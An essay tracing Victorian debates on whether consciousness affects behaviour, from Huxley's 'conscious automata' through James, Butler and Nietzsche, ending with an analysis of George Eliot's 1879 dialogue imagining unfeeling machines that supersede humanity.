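Huxley concluded that consciousness in animals is a "collateral product" of the working body, with no more power over it than a steam-whistle has over a locomotive's machinery. Spalding had made a similar comparison that January, with the noise and smoke of a locomotive. Huxley applied the same view to people. "We are conscious automata," he wrote, and he argued that what we call an act of will is only a sign of the brain state that causes the action.

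Huxley rejected Descartes's doctrine that animals were unconscious, because he could not believe that anything as complex as consciousness had appeared suddenly in human beings with no simpler forms before it. He said he would have been glad to believe that animals felt nothing, given how much pain the struggle for existence must involve. He also quoted the eighteenth-century Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet, who had supposed that God could make an automaton to imitate everything a man does, including the inner motions that produce his ideas. To turn it into a man, God would only have to add a soul that watched the movements and believed itself their author. Bonnet's account implies that removing the soul again would leave a being that talked and reasoned just as the man did but felt nothing.

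Darwin enjoyed the essay but disagreed with it. Burdett (2009), in *Sexual Selection, Automata and Ethics*, quotes a letter in which Darwin told John Collier that he would challenge Huxley to a duel on the subject if he were as well armed as Huxley.

### What the injuries could not prove

Huxley's evidence shows that bodies can do surprisingly complicated things after severe damage, but it is much weaker on whether the damaged animal or man felt anything. Huxley conceded that logic could not refute someone who insisted that a severed spinal cord had its own consciousness, with no way to communicate it to the brain, but he saw no reason to believe in a consciousness that never showed itself.

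The sergeant is a poor example of an insensible machine. He still had his forebrain, and he looked slightly surprised when his paper vanished. Mesnet concluded that F. saw only what he was touching, which sounds more like very narrow awareness than none. Huxley noted that people who lead such double lives remember nothing of one state in the other, but they could have had experiences that they later forgot.

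Even if the frogs and the sergeant felt nothing, it would not follow that consciousness does nothing in those who have it. A man can find his way down a familiar staircase in the dark, but this does not prove that a lamp makes no difference to him when he has one. The frogs also lost something important. Huxley wrote that a frog performs just as well without consciousness as with it, but the frog in his third operation would have starved with food in front of it. It may have lacked only some piece of machinery, or it may have lacked the feeling of hunger.

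The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Animal Automata* made this objection within days of the essay's publication. The sergeant's injury took away both his power to start anything new and most of his consciousness, so nobody could tell whether one loss had caused the other or the wound had caused each separately. The article said the theory would not deserve consideration until someone produced an automaton capable of "striking out a new line of rational action" without knowing that it was rational. This was a sensible test of what mechanism can do, but it would not settle whether consciousness has no effect in human beings, because a person might use feeling to reach a result that a machine reaches by other means.

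The paper's everyday examples were less successful. The writer imagined twins, alike except that one is deaf, who are told bad news. The hearing twin faints and the deaf one does not react. The writer took this as proof that awareness of the news caused the faint. But only one twin's brain received the words, and an automatist can say that this difference alone explains the faint. The writer also asked why, if consciousness is always a spectator, signing a cheque should feel so unlike being about to sneeze. Huxley could answer that different processes in the brain produce different feelings. His theory allows no change in feeling without some change in the brain, so no ordinary experience could count against it.

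The mathematician W. K. Clifford went further than Huxley in *Body and Mind*, a lecture he gave to the Sunday Lecture Society on 1 November 1874, which was later included in *Body and Mind with Other Essays*. To show that even a decision is a physical process, he described an experiment by the Dutch physiologist Donders. A man pressed a key whenever he saw a signal, and Donders timed him. Donders then changed the task so that the signal indicated which hand to use, and measured the extra time the man took to decide. Clifford explained that in the first task the message could go almost straight from eye to hand, but in the second it had to go up to the cerebral hemispheres, where many messages passed back and forth before one came down to the muscles.

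Huxley held that the brain caused feelings, whereas Clifford held that physical events and feelings run side by side without interfering with each other. Clifford said that to call a man's will a link in the physical chain was "nonsense", and compared it to describing a train whose front and rear halves are coupled only by the friendship of the stoker and the guard. He also told his audience that all competent people now accepted this body of doctrine. *Human Automatism* in The Spectator, evidently also by Spalding, replied that its writer could count on one hand the people he knew who both understood the theory and believed it.

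The critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes reversed Huxley's argument. Huxley had reasoned from the frog's spinal cord, which seems to act intelligently without feeling, to the brain. Lewes started with the brain, where feeling plainly seems to guide what we do, and reasoned from it to the cord. He concluded that if the cord also acts intelligently, some dim feeling must be guiding it too. On this reasoning, nothing made of nerves could act intelligently without feeling, although it is unclear whether the same would be true of something made of iron. James remarked that two such arguments could eat each other up forever. Huxley and Lewes both assumed that the brain and the cord work in the same way, and disagreed only about which we understand better.

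### James's loaded dice

James had once been drawn to the theory himself. *A Moralist in an Age of Scientific Analysis and Skepticism* (Leary, 2013) describes an unpublished draft from 1872 in which he argued that brain processes produce all our actions, along with our feelings of effort and decision. By 1879 he had changed his mind. He thought neither side could prove its case with experiments on frogs or claims about what was conceivable, so in *Are We Automata?* (James, 1879) he looked for circumstantial evidence in evolution.

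James argued that consciousness seems to have developed slowly through the animal series, from very little in simple creatures to a great deal in humans, and that organs that develop in this way have a use. Something can be useful only if it has effects, so if he could find a use for consciousness, the conscious-automaton theory would be false.

James looked for a use for consciousness by asking what was wrong with large brains. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres does few things, but does them perfectly every time. James could make such a frog croak once for every pinch under its arms, or stop swimming the moment its hands met a stick. An intact frog might leap, croak, sink or swell up, and a human being is more unpredictable still. This flexibility is an advantage because it lets the brain respond to tiny differences in its surroundings. But an organ that responds to slight causes must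 be finely balanced, and James compared it to a mountain ridge on which a raindrop may run down either side. He concluded that a "hair-trigger organisation" was as likely to produce a crazy act as a sane one, just as dice, unless loaded, are as likely to show the lowest number as the highest.

James thought that consciousness biases what the brain does. Whatever else consciousness does, he said, it always picks out one thing and neglects the rest. In one of his examples, four men tour Europe. One remembers costumes and views, another prices and drainage arrangements, a third restaurants and balls, and the fourth little except his own brooding. In another, a drinker excuses a glass by telling himself that it is only lager, or that it is the Fourth of July. If he can keep his attention on the thought that this is drunkenness, he will put the glass down. In James's account, the brain supplies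 all these ideas, and consciousness strengthens some of the nerve processes and weakens others to favour whatever the creature cares about.

James noted that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate and fades as an action becomes habitual, as one would expect if it served to settle doubtful cases. He added that animals gradually recover abilities lost when surgeons remove part of the brain, as if something were correcting the remaining parts, but he warned against relying too heavily on this evidence.

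James's argument is weakest where he claims that a complicated brain cannot bias itself towards useful actions. He argued that matter has no ideals, and that a locomotive will carry its passengers over an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. This is true of locomotives because nobody had built them to detect open drawbridges. Marshall had already shown, with an imaginary machine, how wheels and bands might favour actions that had turned out well. Natural selection could build the same bias into a brain by killing off animals whose brains tended to do crazy things. Towards the end of his article, James partly conceded this, allowing that, with better knowledge, an unstable brain might prove capable of acting appropriately on average without help from consciousness.

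### Useless things that evolve anyway

James's opening step is also open to doubt, because a useless trait can evolve as the by-product of a useful one. Hearts evolved because they pump blood, and they also thump. An animal with a silent heart would live just as long, but the thump evolved anyway because strong hearts thump strongly. Applying James's reasoning about consciousness to the thump would lead to the false conclusion that the noise helps circulate the blood.

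Huxley had already called consciousness a collateral product. If a complicated brain produces feeling as a working heart produces sound, feeling will increase as brains become more complicated, even if it has no use. James conceded that people who smiled at calling consciousness an "organ" might have the right instinct. A by-product can be useful, as the sound of a heartbeat is to a doctor, but gradual evolution does not prove that a trait is useful.

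The by-product reply is weaker against another of James's arguments, about pleasure and pain. Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation hurt, while food, rest and warmth are pleasant. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection. James's example was an animal that enjoyed suffocating, which would keep its head under water and live for four or five minutes. But this explanation works only if feelings affect behavior. If they don't, burning could feel pleasant and breathing painful, and animals would behave exactly as they do now. James replied that exceptions such as drunkenness, which are pleasant but harmful, are neither vital nor universal. Following the physiologist Fick, he said that if rivers ran with alcohol, we would either have come to hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

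The same argument appears in *The Automatist Theory*, a January 1875 letter in The Spectator. Its wording and list of examples are so close to those in James's article that James may well have written it.

Hodgson had seen the difficulty in 1870. He agreed that the match between pain and harm was wonderful, but thought it no more wonderful than the way plants are organised for their own good, and nobody supposes that feelings guide a plant. An automatist can make this argument more precise. Selection favours brains that enter a certain state when something burns the skin, because that state makes the animal pull away. If, by a law of nature, this state also produces pain, then pain will accompany burns without having any effect. This explains the match, but only by assuming a law that happens to attach an unpleasant feeling to the state that causes avoidance. Animals would have survived equally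 well if the law had attached a pleasant feeling instead. James's explanation is stronger on this point because it does not depend on such a coincidence.

James also wrote in 1890 that, if the theory were true, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely could explain every word and crossing-out in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without admitting that Shakespeare had a single thought. The same applies to Huxley's essay, since on his own theory his consciousness had nothing to do with his writing that we are conscious. This is not a contradiction, but it makes it hard to see how he could have known that we are. *The Poetry of Conscious Automatism* (2024), a study of the theory's literary influence, argues that by taking consciousness out of science Huxley left it to literature.

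### When selection could remove consciousness

None of the automatists predicted that evolution would eliminate consciousness. Their theory gives no reason to expect it to, because natural selection removes a useless trait only if the trait also reduces survival or reproduction.

A modern calculation, which no Victorian made, shows how much depends on the cost. Imagine a population in which each individual inherits one copy of a gene from one parent, an arrangement that biologists call haploid. Most individuals are conscious. One in a hundred carries a variant of the gene that makes it behave in exactly the same way but feel nothing. Suppose that consciousness uses up enough food or time for the unconscious individuals to leave 101 offspring for every 100 that the others leave. The ratio of unconscious to conscious individuals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation,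 so after *t* generations it is

(1/99) × 1.01^*t*.

The variant makes up 99% of the population when this ratio reaches 99. That requires 1.01^*t* to equal 99 × 99, or 9,801, so *t* is ln 9,801 divided by ln 1.01, which is about 920 generations. With 25 years to a generation, as in human beings, it would take roughly 23,000 years. Other costs give these results:

| Extra offspring of the unconscious variant | Generations to go from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 per generation |
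|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 96 | 2,400 |
| 1% | about 920 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | about 9,200 | 230,000 |
| none | selection never does it | – |

In the last row, only chance can change the proportions. The variant could still spread to everyone, but the odds of that are 1 in 100, the same as its starting share. If it did, it would take about two million generations on average in a steady population of a million.

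The automatists left it unclear whether consciousness uses any of the body's energy. Spalding thought consciousness did nothing, and his argument implies that it also used no energy, because all the energy that enters the nerves comes out again as movement. George Eliot's phrase for it in 1879, an "idle parasite", suggests that it does use energy, since parasites feed on their hosts. Huxley's comparison of it to a steam whistle, taken literally, suggests the same, because a whistle uses steam that could have turned the wheels.

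The energy used to produce consciousness would matter only if evolution could save it. Huxley wrote in one place that the nervous system contains "special apparatus" for producing conscious states. If that apparatus were separate from the parts that do the thinking, a mutation might shrink it and reduce the food the animal needed. Elsewhere he compared the brain's production of sensation to the heat that an iron rod gives off when hammered. In that case, any brain that did the work would also produce the feeling, so evolution could not remove one and keep the other. The calculation assumes that an animal could behave identically without feeling anything, which would be impossible if consciousness were a true by-product.

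Consciousness could also disappear if a mechanism that had never produced it did the brain's work better than the brain. Locomotives replaced coach-horses because they were faster and pulled more. A horse feels the strain of pulling and a locomotive presumably doesn't, so feeling disappeared from the job, though no railway company chose engines for that reason. If machines replaced us in the same way, it would make no difference whether our consciousness had used up resources, used none, or even been useful. Even if James was right that a human brain without consciousness would behave erratically, a machine might avoid this by some other means.

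This route requires the winning machines to feel nothing, and the conscious-automaton theory cannot show that they would. Spalding had noticed the problem in December 1871, while looking for a comparison for a conscious body whose physical workings needed no help from consciousness. He proposed imagining that consciousness accompanies the working of a steam-engine, although we can perceive no sign of it. If his theory was right, there would be no sign, because an engine that felt something would run exactly like one that felt nothing.

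## Consciousness as a passing stage between instinct and habit, 1855 to 1890

Samuel Butler began *Life and Habit* (dated 1878 but on sale by the end of 1877) with a practised pianist, who can play a four-part fugue while talking about something else. The pianist may strike four or five thousand notes in four or five minutes, keeping the four parts distinct, and afterwards remember hardly any of it. If asked to start from a bar in the middle, he has to go back to the beginning of the phrase, or even of the movement. He stumbles if he tries to attend to the details, although he once had to think about every note, to the point of "positive distress".

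The pianist's example suggests how conscious creatures could become unconscious even if Huxley was wrong that consciousness has no effects. The pianist needed consciousness to learn the piece, but it faded once he had learned it. If a species mastered its whole way of life as thoroughly as he mastered his fugue, it might have nothing left to be conscious of. William James's argument that consciousness is useful doesn't rule this out, because consciousness could be useful during learning and unnecessary afterward.

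Butler compared several skills by how long we have practised them. A pianist can stop whenever he likes. A fast writer finds it hard to stop halfway through a letter of the alphabet, and a reader halfway through a word. A runner cannot stop within a step or two without losing his balance, and he will probably fall if he suddenly tries to observe his own muscles. Butler concluded that the longer we practise, the less doubt remains and the less we notice. He placed consciousness of what we know in a "twilight" between complete ignorance and complete knowledge. Being conscious of knowing something, he wrote, "implies the presence of more or less novelty and doubt".

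It is less clear what the pianist has lost. Butler supposed the pianist truly exercised his attention as many as ten thousand times in five minutes, though each time "to an infinitesimally small extent". In that case he may still feel something as he plays the notes, even though he does not notice them. He is also wide awake and enjoying a conversation. His poor memory of the performance is weak evidence that he felt nothing, because people forget experiences, as Mesnet's sergeant may have done.

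Butler sometimes treated unconsciousness as a lack of sensation and sometimes as a lack of self-knowledge. He wrote that the best thief is the kleptomaniac, who can steal a horse "as it were by a reflex action" and would be shocked to learn that he steals at all. Such a man has limited self-knowledge, but he presumably still has sensations, such as the feel of the reins in his hand.

### Spencer, Carpenter and Maudsley on learned automatism

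Herbert Spencer had published a more sober version of the idea in 1855, in *The Principles of Psychology*. He regarded mental life as a creature adjusting its inner connections to those in the outside world. A reflex is enough when the outer connection is simple and constant. When circumstances are complicated and each combination is rare, the creature responds uncertainly, and memory, reason and will develop. Repetition then makes the response certain again. Memory, he wrote, belongs to mental states that are still being organised, and it "disappears when the organization of them is complete". He called instinct a kind of organised memory. Because he believed offspring inherit the effects of practice, he thought a whole race could turn its experience into instinct.

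Spencer expected this process to continue with new material. Once simple relations become automatic, he argued, the creature can take in more complex ones, which occupy its memory until it has mastered them too. For example, a child who no longer has to spell out the words can start to follow the story. John Stuart Mill liked the general approach. In a letter that Young quotes in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century* (1970), he praised Spencer and the psychologist Alexander Bain for connecting the conscious operations of the mind with the "unconscious organic actions of the nerves".

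In *Principles of Mental Physiology* (1874), W. B. Carpenter also drew on habit to explain unconscious cerebration, the mental work that goes on outside awareness. He compared it to a regular walk. The walker decides to set out, but while he thinks about something else, his legs move and his eyes guide them "not only automatically, but unconsciously." The will was still in charge in this account, because the walker had chosen to set out.

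The comparison fails in one respect, because the walk is an old habit, whereas the brain's unconscious work, as Carpenter described it, produces new ideas and new combinations of ideas. If he was right, some new tasks do not need consciousness at every stage. That counts against Butler's rule that we do unconsciously only what we have already mastered.

The physician Henry Maudsley gave the will a much smaller role. In lectures to the Royal College of Physicians, published in *Body and Mind* (1870), he concluded from Pflüger's headless frog that actions can look designed and still be unconscious. He then argued that actions we consciously design at first become unconscious through repetition. A man undresses in his usual order while thinking about other things, and afterwards cannot say whether he wound his watch. Some epileptics keep working through a brief seizure and never know that their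 consciousness lapsed.

Maudsley also used the example of the pianist, eight years before the date on Butler's book. The pupil has to call each note to mind, but in the skilled player the ideas have become as automatic as the movements. "The more sure and perfect, indeed, memory becomes, the more unconscious it becomes," he wrote, and he thought the same was true of willing. He thought metaphysicians had invented "the will" as something separate from particular acts of willing, so his account had nothing like Carpenter's walker in charge. He described all this without alarm in the lecture, and his gloomiest thoughts about the future of the species came later, in *Body and Will*.

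Maudsley used the word "memory" so broadly that he found it in every part of the body. His evidence was that smallpox marks the constitution for life and that the scar on a child's finger grows as the finger grows. These cases show that a body can store the effects of its past without consciousness. But neither effect began as a conscious effort, so they give no reason to think that whatever is automatic now was once conscious.

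### Hartmann and Nietzsche

The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann predicted a far grander end for consciousness. His *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) held that a single unconscious being, made up of will and idea, lies behind everything that exists, and that its blind will created the world. Hartmann thought that willing always produces more pain than pleasure, so it would have been better if the world had never existed.

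Hartmann saw consciousness growing without a break from the first cell to modern humanity, and he agreed that this made it look like nature's goal. But he thought consciousness for its own sake would be "a vain self-mirroring" that only made a miserable world suffer twice. Its purpose, he argued, was to free the intellect from the will. He expected the intellect eventually to understand that all willing leads to misery. People would then resolve together to stop willing, and the universe would vanish, along with consciousness.

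Hartmann set three conditions for this. Most of the spirit active in the universe must be in human beings, or the rest of the universe would carry on without them. Humanity must feel, as well as believe, that existence is futile. People everywhere must also be able to communicate well enough to make the decision at the same moment. He thought mass suicide would achieve nothing, because the Unconscious would take the next opportunity to make another human being or something similar. He also allowed that a successor to humanity, a higher race of animals with more consciousness than we have, might have to finish the work.

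Butler argued that consciousness dwindles as skill increases, whereas Hartmann thought it would be clearest just before the end and would disappear because people chose to end it. Habit plays only a secondary role in Hartmann's account. He expected "habit and hereditary influence" to weaken the passions that attach us to life, and he looked forward to the result as a release from pain.

Butler translated Hartmann's chapter on instinct for his own *Unconscious Memory* (1880) and added notes explaining where he differed. In his introduction to the 1910 edition, the zoologist Marcus Hartog wrote that Hartmann had turned the Unconscious into an all-ruling personality, whereas Butler meant only that unconscious processes play a large part in mind and memory. Butler's example of the pianist does not depend on a cosmic will, and without such a will Hartmann's argument does not lead to the end of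 consciousness.

Friedrich Nietzsche mocked Hartmann's book as a "philosophy of unconscious irony", but he shared some of its suspicion of consciousness. In section 11 of *The Gay Science* (1882) he called consciousness "the last and latest development of the organic", and therefore the least finished and the weakest. He argued that any function endangers its owner until it matures, and that conscious misjudgement would have destroyed humanity if the instincts had not been much stronger. He wrote that people were only beginning to notice the task of absorbing knowledge so thoroughly that it became instinctive.

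Nietzsche welcomed that change, but he did not say that consciousness was disappearing, since an unfinished organ might still be growing. He even thought it lucky that people believed they already possessed consciousness in full, because they had therefore made little effort to acquire it and so had kept it from maturing too fast.

In section 354 of *The Gay Science*, which he added in 1887, Nietzsche asked what consciousness was for, since we could think, feel, will and remember without being conscious of it. He proposed that it had developed only because people needed to communicate. Human beings, he argued, were the most endangered animals and needed one another's help, so they had to know what they lacked in order to tell others. A solitary beast of prey would not have needed consciousness. He called its growth a danger, and said that anyone living among the most conscious Europeans knew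 it was a disease.

Nietzsche used "consciousness" to mean awareness of one's own states, above all in words. He listed feeling among the things that can go on without it, so a creature unconscious in his sense might still suffer. His theory gives no reason to expect consciousness to fade. If members of a species came to depend on one another more and more, they would have more to communicate and, on his account, would become more conscious.

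### From one pianist to a species

However automatic a skill becomes, it dies with the person who learned it unless something passes it on, and Butler thought that unconscious memory did this. He argued that anyone who does something complicated without thinking must have done it many times before. A newborn baby breathes and digests without having practised since birth, so Butler concluded that it had practised in the persons of its ancestors. He held that parent and child are in a real sense one person, and that the child unconsciously remembers what it did in earlier generations.

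One of Butler's own examples, Zerah Colburn, seems to show that the brain can do difficult work unconsciously without a long period of doing it consciously first. Colburn was a boy of eight who could do difficult sums in his head. When someone asked him for the square root of 106,929, he answered 327 before anyone could write the number down, and said he did not know how such answers came to him. Butler replied that gifted people learn with so little effort that they forget the effort. But Colburn had not had years of practice, and it is hard to believe that his ancestors had spent generations calculating square roots.

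Hartog recalled in his introduction to *Unconscious Memory* that professional biologists took *Life and Habit* for a gigantic joke. They had been kinder to the physiologist Ewald Hering, who proposed the same central idea in an 1870 lecture. The zoologist Ray Lankester praised it in *Nature*, but when he reprinted his article in 1890, he added an apology for ever having supported use-inheritance. Without use-inheritance, Butler and Spencer could not explain how one person's practice could become an instinct in someone else.

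Natural selection can also make a learned behaviour instinctive. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, in *Mental Development in the Child and the Race* (1895), called consciousness "a higher sphere of organic accommodation", by which he meant adjustment to new conditions. In 1896 he explained how learning might guide evolution. If every member of a species has to learn to avoid the same poisonous berry, those born with a slight dislike of it learn sooner, make fewer dangerous mistakes and leave more offspring. After many generations the species may avoid the berry without having to learn to, although no animal has inherited what its parents learned.

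This works only if the lesson stays the same for a very long time, as it does for walking but not for playing fugues. Most Victorian work did not meet this condition either, since an engine-driver's job might change completely within his lifetime.

An inborn response can also be conscious. A baby pulls its foot away from a pin without having learned to, and it cries. Hunger is an even harder case for Butler. Animals had to find food before they evolved legs, so by his rule hunger should be one of the things we are least conscious of. He might have answered that hunger, like the awareness of breathing when something obstructs it, signals that something has gone wrong. But we also feel hungry before dinner, when nothing is new or in doubt. Long familiarity can remove the need to think about an action without removing the feeling that prompts it.

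### A world with nothing left to learn

Under Butler's rule, consciousness also returns when a routine is interrupted. He observed that the noise of the propeller disturbs passengers who have just boarded an Atlantic steamer, but that after a short time they are disturbed when it stops. A paid copyist does not notice the subject of what he is copying until an unfamiliar word makes him aware of what he is doing. If consciousness accompanies novelty and doubt, a species could lose it for good only in a world that had stopped changing.

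In a later chapter of *Life and Habit*, Butler wrote that every instinct must once have passed through the laborious, intelligent stage that civilisation and mechanical invention were then going through. He predicted that customs and machines would one day reach "the unconscious state of equilibrium" that we see in bees and ants. He called this "the true millennium" and was somewhat pleased that it was still distant.

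It is hard to tell how far Butler was teasing. He plainly preferred people who do things well without examining themselves, and he joked that by writing at all he had put himself among the damned. He also remarked that ants and bees seem happy, which would be a strange thing to say if he thought they felt nothing. He was at least half attracted to the state that George Eliot called "unconscious perfection" in 1879.

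Much depends on whether new problems keep arriving, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a people faces 100 kinds of problem that need conscious attention, and each generation makes a tenth of them automatic for its descendants.

- If no new problems appear, 90 are left after one generation and 81 after two. After 44 generations, fewer than one is left.
- If five new kinds appear in every generation, the number falls towards 50 and stays there, because a tenth of 50 is 5.
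- If every problem that people master leads them to a new one, the number stays at 100.

Spencer's account is closest to the last case, and there are good reasons to think Victorian life was too. The railway spared people long journeys on foot, but they then had to deal with signalling, timetables and collisions. Rivals also create novelty, since a tradesman who has perfected his routine still has to respond when a competitor improves on it.

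In his chapter on habit in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James described living creatures as "bundles of habits" and thought people should be glad of it. He advised readers to make as many useful actions as possible automatic, as early in life as they could. The more daily details they handed over to "the effortless custody of automatism", he argued, the more their higher powers would be free for their proper work. He compared habits to invested capital, which lets its owner live at ease on the interest, and he pitied the man who has to deliberate every time he lights a cigar or goes to bed.

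James also knew how firmly habits can hold people. He describes a man who grew up poor and now has plenty of money. Shopkeepers serve him as eagerly as they would any "swell", but he "simply cannot buy the right things". James recommended doing something difficult every day or two, only because one would rather not, to keep the power of effort alive. This advice suggests that people do not always use the attention freed by habit for harder work, as with Butler's pianist, who used his to chat.

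Still, one person who spends his spare attention on chatter does not make the species less conscious, as long as other people keep facing new problems and need consciousness to deal with them. Spencer and James both thought they did. Carpenter's account of new ideas forming outside awareness gave some reason to doubt this, as did Alfred Marshall's imaginary machine, which learned to avoid flames using wheels and bands. If a mechanism can learn without feeling anything, a world that never runs out of problems will always have a use for learners, but those learners need not be conscious.

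## George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", 1879

George Eliot imagined a planet of machines that learn without being conscious in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), a short dialogue near the end of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Samuel Butler had described machines that supersede people, and Huxley had argued that consciousness has no effect on what people do. Eliot combined the two ideas by imagining machines that supersede people without feeling anything.

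The narrator, Theophrastus, shares his name with a pupil of Aristotle who wrote sketches of human types. The narrator argues with his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation" and who trusts that our world will one day be the best of all possible worlds. Theophrastus reports the conversation, so we hear Trost only through an opponent, who remarks on the "peculiar nasal note of scorn" in Trost's voice. According to Small (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence*, Eliot's partner, George Henry Lewes, sent the book to its publisher on 21 November 1878, nine days before he died.

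The argument begins when the sight of people doing dirty work depresses Theophrastus, and Trost assures him that machines will soon do it all. Theophrastus finds this less consoling than Trost intends. He says that some people are not fit for anything higher, and he half wishes for "an occasional famine of invention".

### The coin-weigher and the logical piano

Theophrastus's first example is a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns. He calls it a "little steel Rhadamanthus", after a judge of the dead in Greek myth. It balances each coin for a fraction of a second, then sends it one way if it is heavy enough and the other if it is too light. Small traces the design to William Cotton, a governor of the Bank, and to a prototype of 1842 that the engineers Napier & Son improved. The machine was in regular use by 1866, so it was not new in 1879.

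The machine weighed coins faster than a clerk and treated them all alike, but Parliament had set the limit it applied. In 1870 the lowest legal weight of a sovereign was fixed at 122.5 grains, about three-quarters of a grain less than a new one weighed.

He has also heard of newer instruments. Thermopiles turn slight differences in temperature into an electric current, and Thomas Edison's tasimeter, new in 1878, registered even fainter heat. Wires and needles time people's reactions "so as to exclude flattering opinion". A microphone picks up the footsteps of a fly, and he expects that it will soon pick up our follies talking in our brains. In *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024), Sally Shuttleworth connects this list with the machines Eliot saw on visits to laboratories. Physiologists were using self-recording instruments to measure the body, and some believed the instruments could also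 record thought and emotion.

One item on the list is "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". Shuttleworth argues that Eliot meant the Logical Piano, which the economist W. S. Jevons built in the 1860s. The Science Bookstore's *the jevons logic machine 1870* (2019) quotes the historian William Aspray, who describes it as a box about three feet high with a keyboard like a piano's. Its face displayed the possible combinations of the terms in an argument. The user entered each premise on the keys, and rods removed the combinations that contradicted it.

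Take the premises "every sovereign is gold" and "everything gold is metal". They contain three terms, and since any object either fits or fails to fit each one, there are eight combinations:

| Sovereign? | Gold? | Metal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stays |
| yes | yes | no | second premise removes it |
| yes | no | yes | first premise removes it |
| yes | no | no | first premise removes it |
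| no | yes | yes | stays |
| no | yes | no | second premise removes it |
| no | no | yes | stays |
| no | no | no | stays |

Only one of the four remaining combinations includes a sovereign, and in that one it is metal, so every sovereign is metal. The machine would have produced the same conclusion if someone had entered "every sovereign is cheese" and "all cheese is metal".

Theophrastus expects inventors to improve this device into "an automaton for finding true premises". That is much harder, because rearranging terms cannot reveal what sovereigns are made of. The coin-weigher makes his expectation a little less far-fetched, since it does find true premises of one narrow kind, such as "this coin is light". If engineers connected it to Jevons's keyboard, the two machines could establish that a coin was not legal tender without anybody thinking about the coin, though somebody would still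 have had to choose the question.

Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026) quotes Jevons's claim that machinery could, at least in theory, rival the most practised mathematicians in every branch of their subject. According to the Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons*, some of his contemporaries doubted that his machine automated anything difficult or worthwhile. Theophrastus treats these devices as the first members of a new race. He asks whether our successors will be "steely organisms" that do everything we do, and more, without our blunders.

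### Trost's case for the human race

Trost replies that machines are our slaves and that "when we cease, they cease." He says that people have to tend them and interpret the reports they bring. He sees them as more powerful extensions of our own limbs and finger-tips, and argues that each new machine takes fresh skill to build and often a sharper mind to read.

This description fits a thermopile well, since its reading is of no use until someone looks at the needle, but it doesn't fit the coin-weigher, which acts on its own reading. Trost's point about maintenance is stronger, because the coin-weigher would soon stop if nobody oiled it.

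The German philosopher Ernst Kapp had developed the idea of machines as limbs more fully two years earlier, in *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877). Kapp held that people project their own organs into their tools, usually without noticing, and then use the tools to understand themselves. A hammer repeats the forearm and fist. He thought this process never ends, because each discovery about the outside world teaches us about ourselves, which changes what we make. Small finds no record that Eliot knew Kapp's book, but both writers drew on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who saw God as a projection of human nature and whose *Essence of Christianity* Eliot had translated.

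Kapp's theory supports Trost's belief that better machines will produce better thinkers. It gives less support to his claim that machines must always depend on us, because something that begins as part of a person can later become independent, as a child does.

Theophrastus uses Trost's own opinions against him. He asks why machines, if they need less attention as they improve, should not eventually feed, repair and reproduce themselves. The trend alone doesn't show that they will, because the attention a machine needs could halve every year without ever reaching zero. But Trost has no argument that complete independence is impossible, and weeds already feed and repair themselves without human help.

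Theophrastus then imagines a parliament of machines. One honourable instrument discharges a current into another, "entirely without animosity". The discharge alters the Estimates (the government's spending plans), which in turn affect the Funds (government securities). People called the Funds "sensitive" because their price reacted to news, an analogy Theophrastus considers vain. His machines would carry out all the business of government in the same way, without the "fussy accompaniment" of consciousness.

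Trost then loses his temper and makes his best argument. He says that the human race will be the "nervous centre" of the mechanical world. If pressing a brass button could clear all the refuse from London, he argues, many brains would be free to study what the new instruments revealed, which would occupy minds much stronger than Theophrastus's for ages. This makes some sense, because a better telescope does give astronomers more to explain. Trost weakens the argument somewhat by also expecting instruments to measure the vortices that produce epic poems.

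Trost has shown that there would be plenty of thinking to do, but not that people would do it. Theophrastus had already mentioned machines that draw conclusions. Trost also doesn't explain how a man who has swept streets for thirty years would take up astronomy.

An economist could help him with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one hour a machine can work out 100 tables of star positions or sort 50 sacks of refuse, while a person can work out 1 table or sort 10 sacks. For each sack sorted, the machine gives up 2 tables, but the person gives up only a tenth of a table. As long as machines are scarce, more gets done if they work out the tables and people sort the refuse.

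Everyone therefore has a job, but it is the one Trost had promised to free them from. They keep it only until a machine that can sort five people's sacks costs less to run than those five people cost to employ.

### How the human race ends

Theophrastus meekly agrees that he has a feeble mind, and says this puts him closer than Trost to the human average. He asks Trost to think of him as "a sort of reflective and experienced carp", who can easily imagine a world without carp. He suggests that energetic people find it hardest to imagine their own deaths. This may explain Trost's confidence, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

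His full prediction has four stages:

1. Machines take over more and more work, and human beings decline in number and quality as the demand for their powers falls.
2. A machine appears that can find its own materials, replace its worn parts and reproduce by splitting or budding. People may design it, or it may arise by accident from some other invention.
3. Natural selection drives out what is left of humanity.
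4. The machines carry on alone.

As humanity declines, most people grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from having nothing to do, and have few and sickly children. The remaining inventors and calculators wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines discover, and go out "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

It isn't obvious why idle people would have fewer children. If unemployment leaves them too poor to feed a family, the machines are no longer serving everyone, and Eliot would need to say who owns them. If the machines feed everyone, the population might grow, as rabbit populations do when food is plentiful. The dying out of the exhausted inventors is more believable. They go last, and by then the machines can reproduce without them.

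In defence of the second stage, Theophrastus challenges Trost to show why such a machine should never appear, and observes that each new combination of parts has effects its inventor did not foresee. This is a reason to expect unforeseen effects, but most of those that machinery has had so far have been breakdowns. Selection could not help produce the first self-reproducing machine, because it acts only on things that already reproduce. Eliot's argument also doesn't need such a machine, since Butler had already pointed out that a whole industry can reproduce a machine that cannot reproduce itself.

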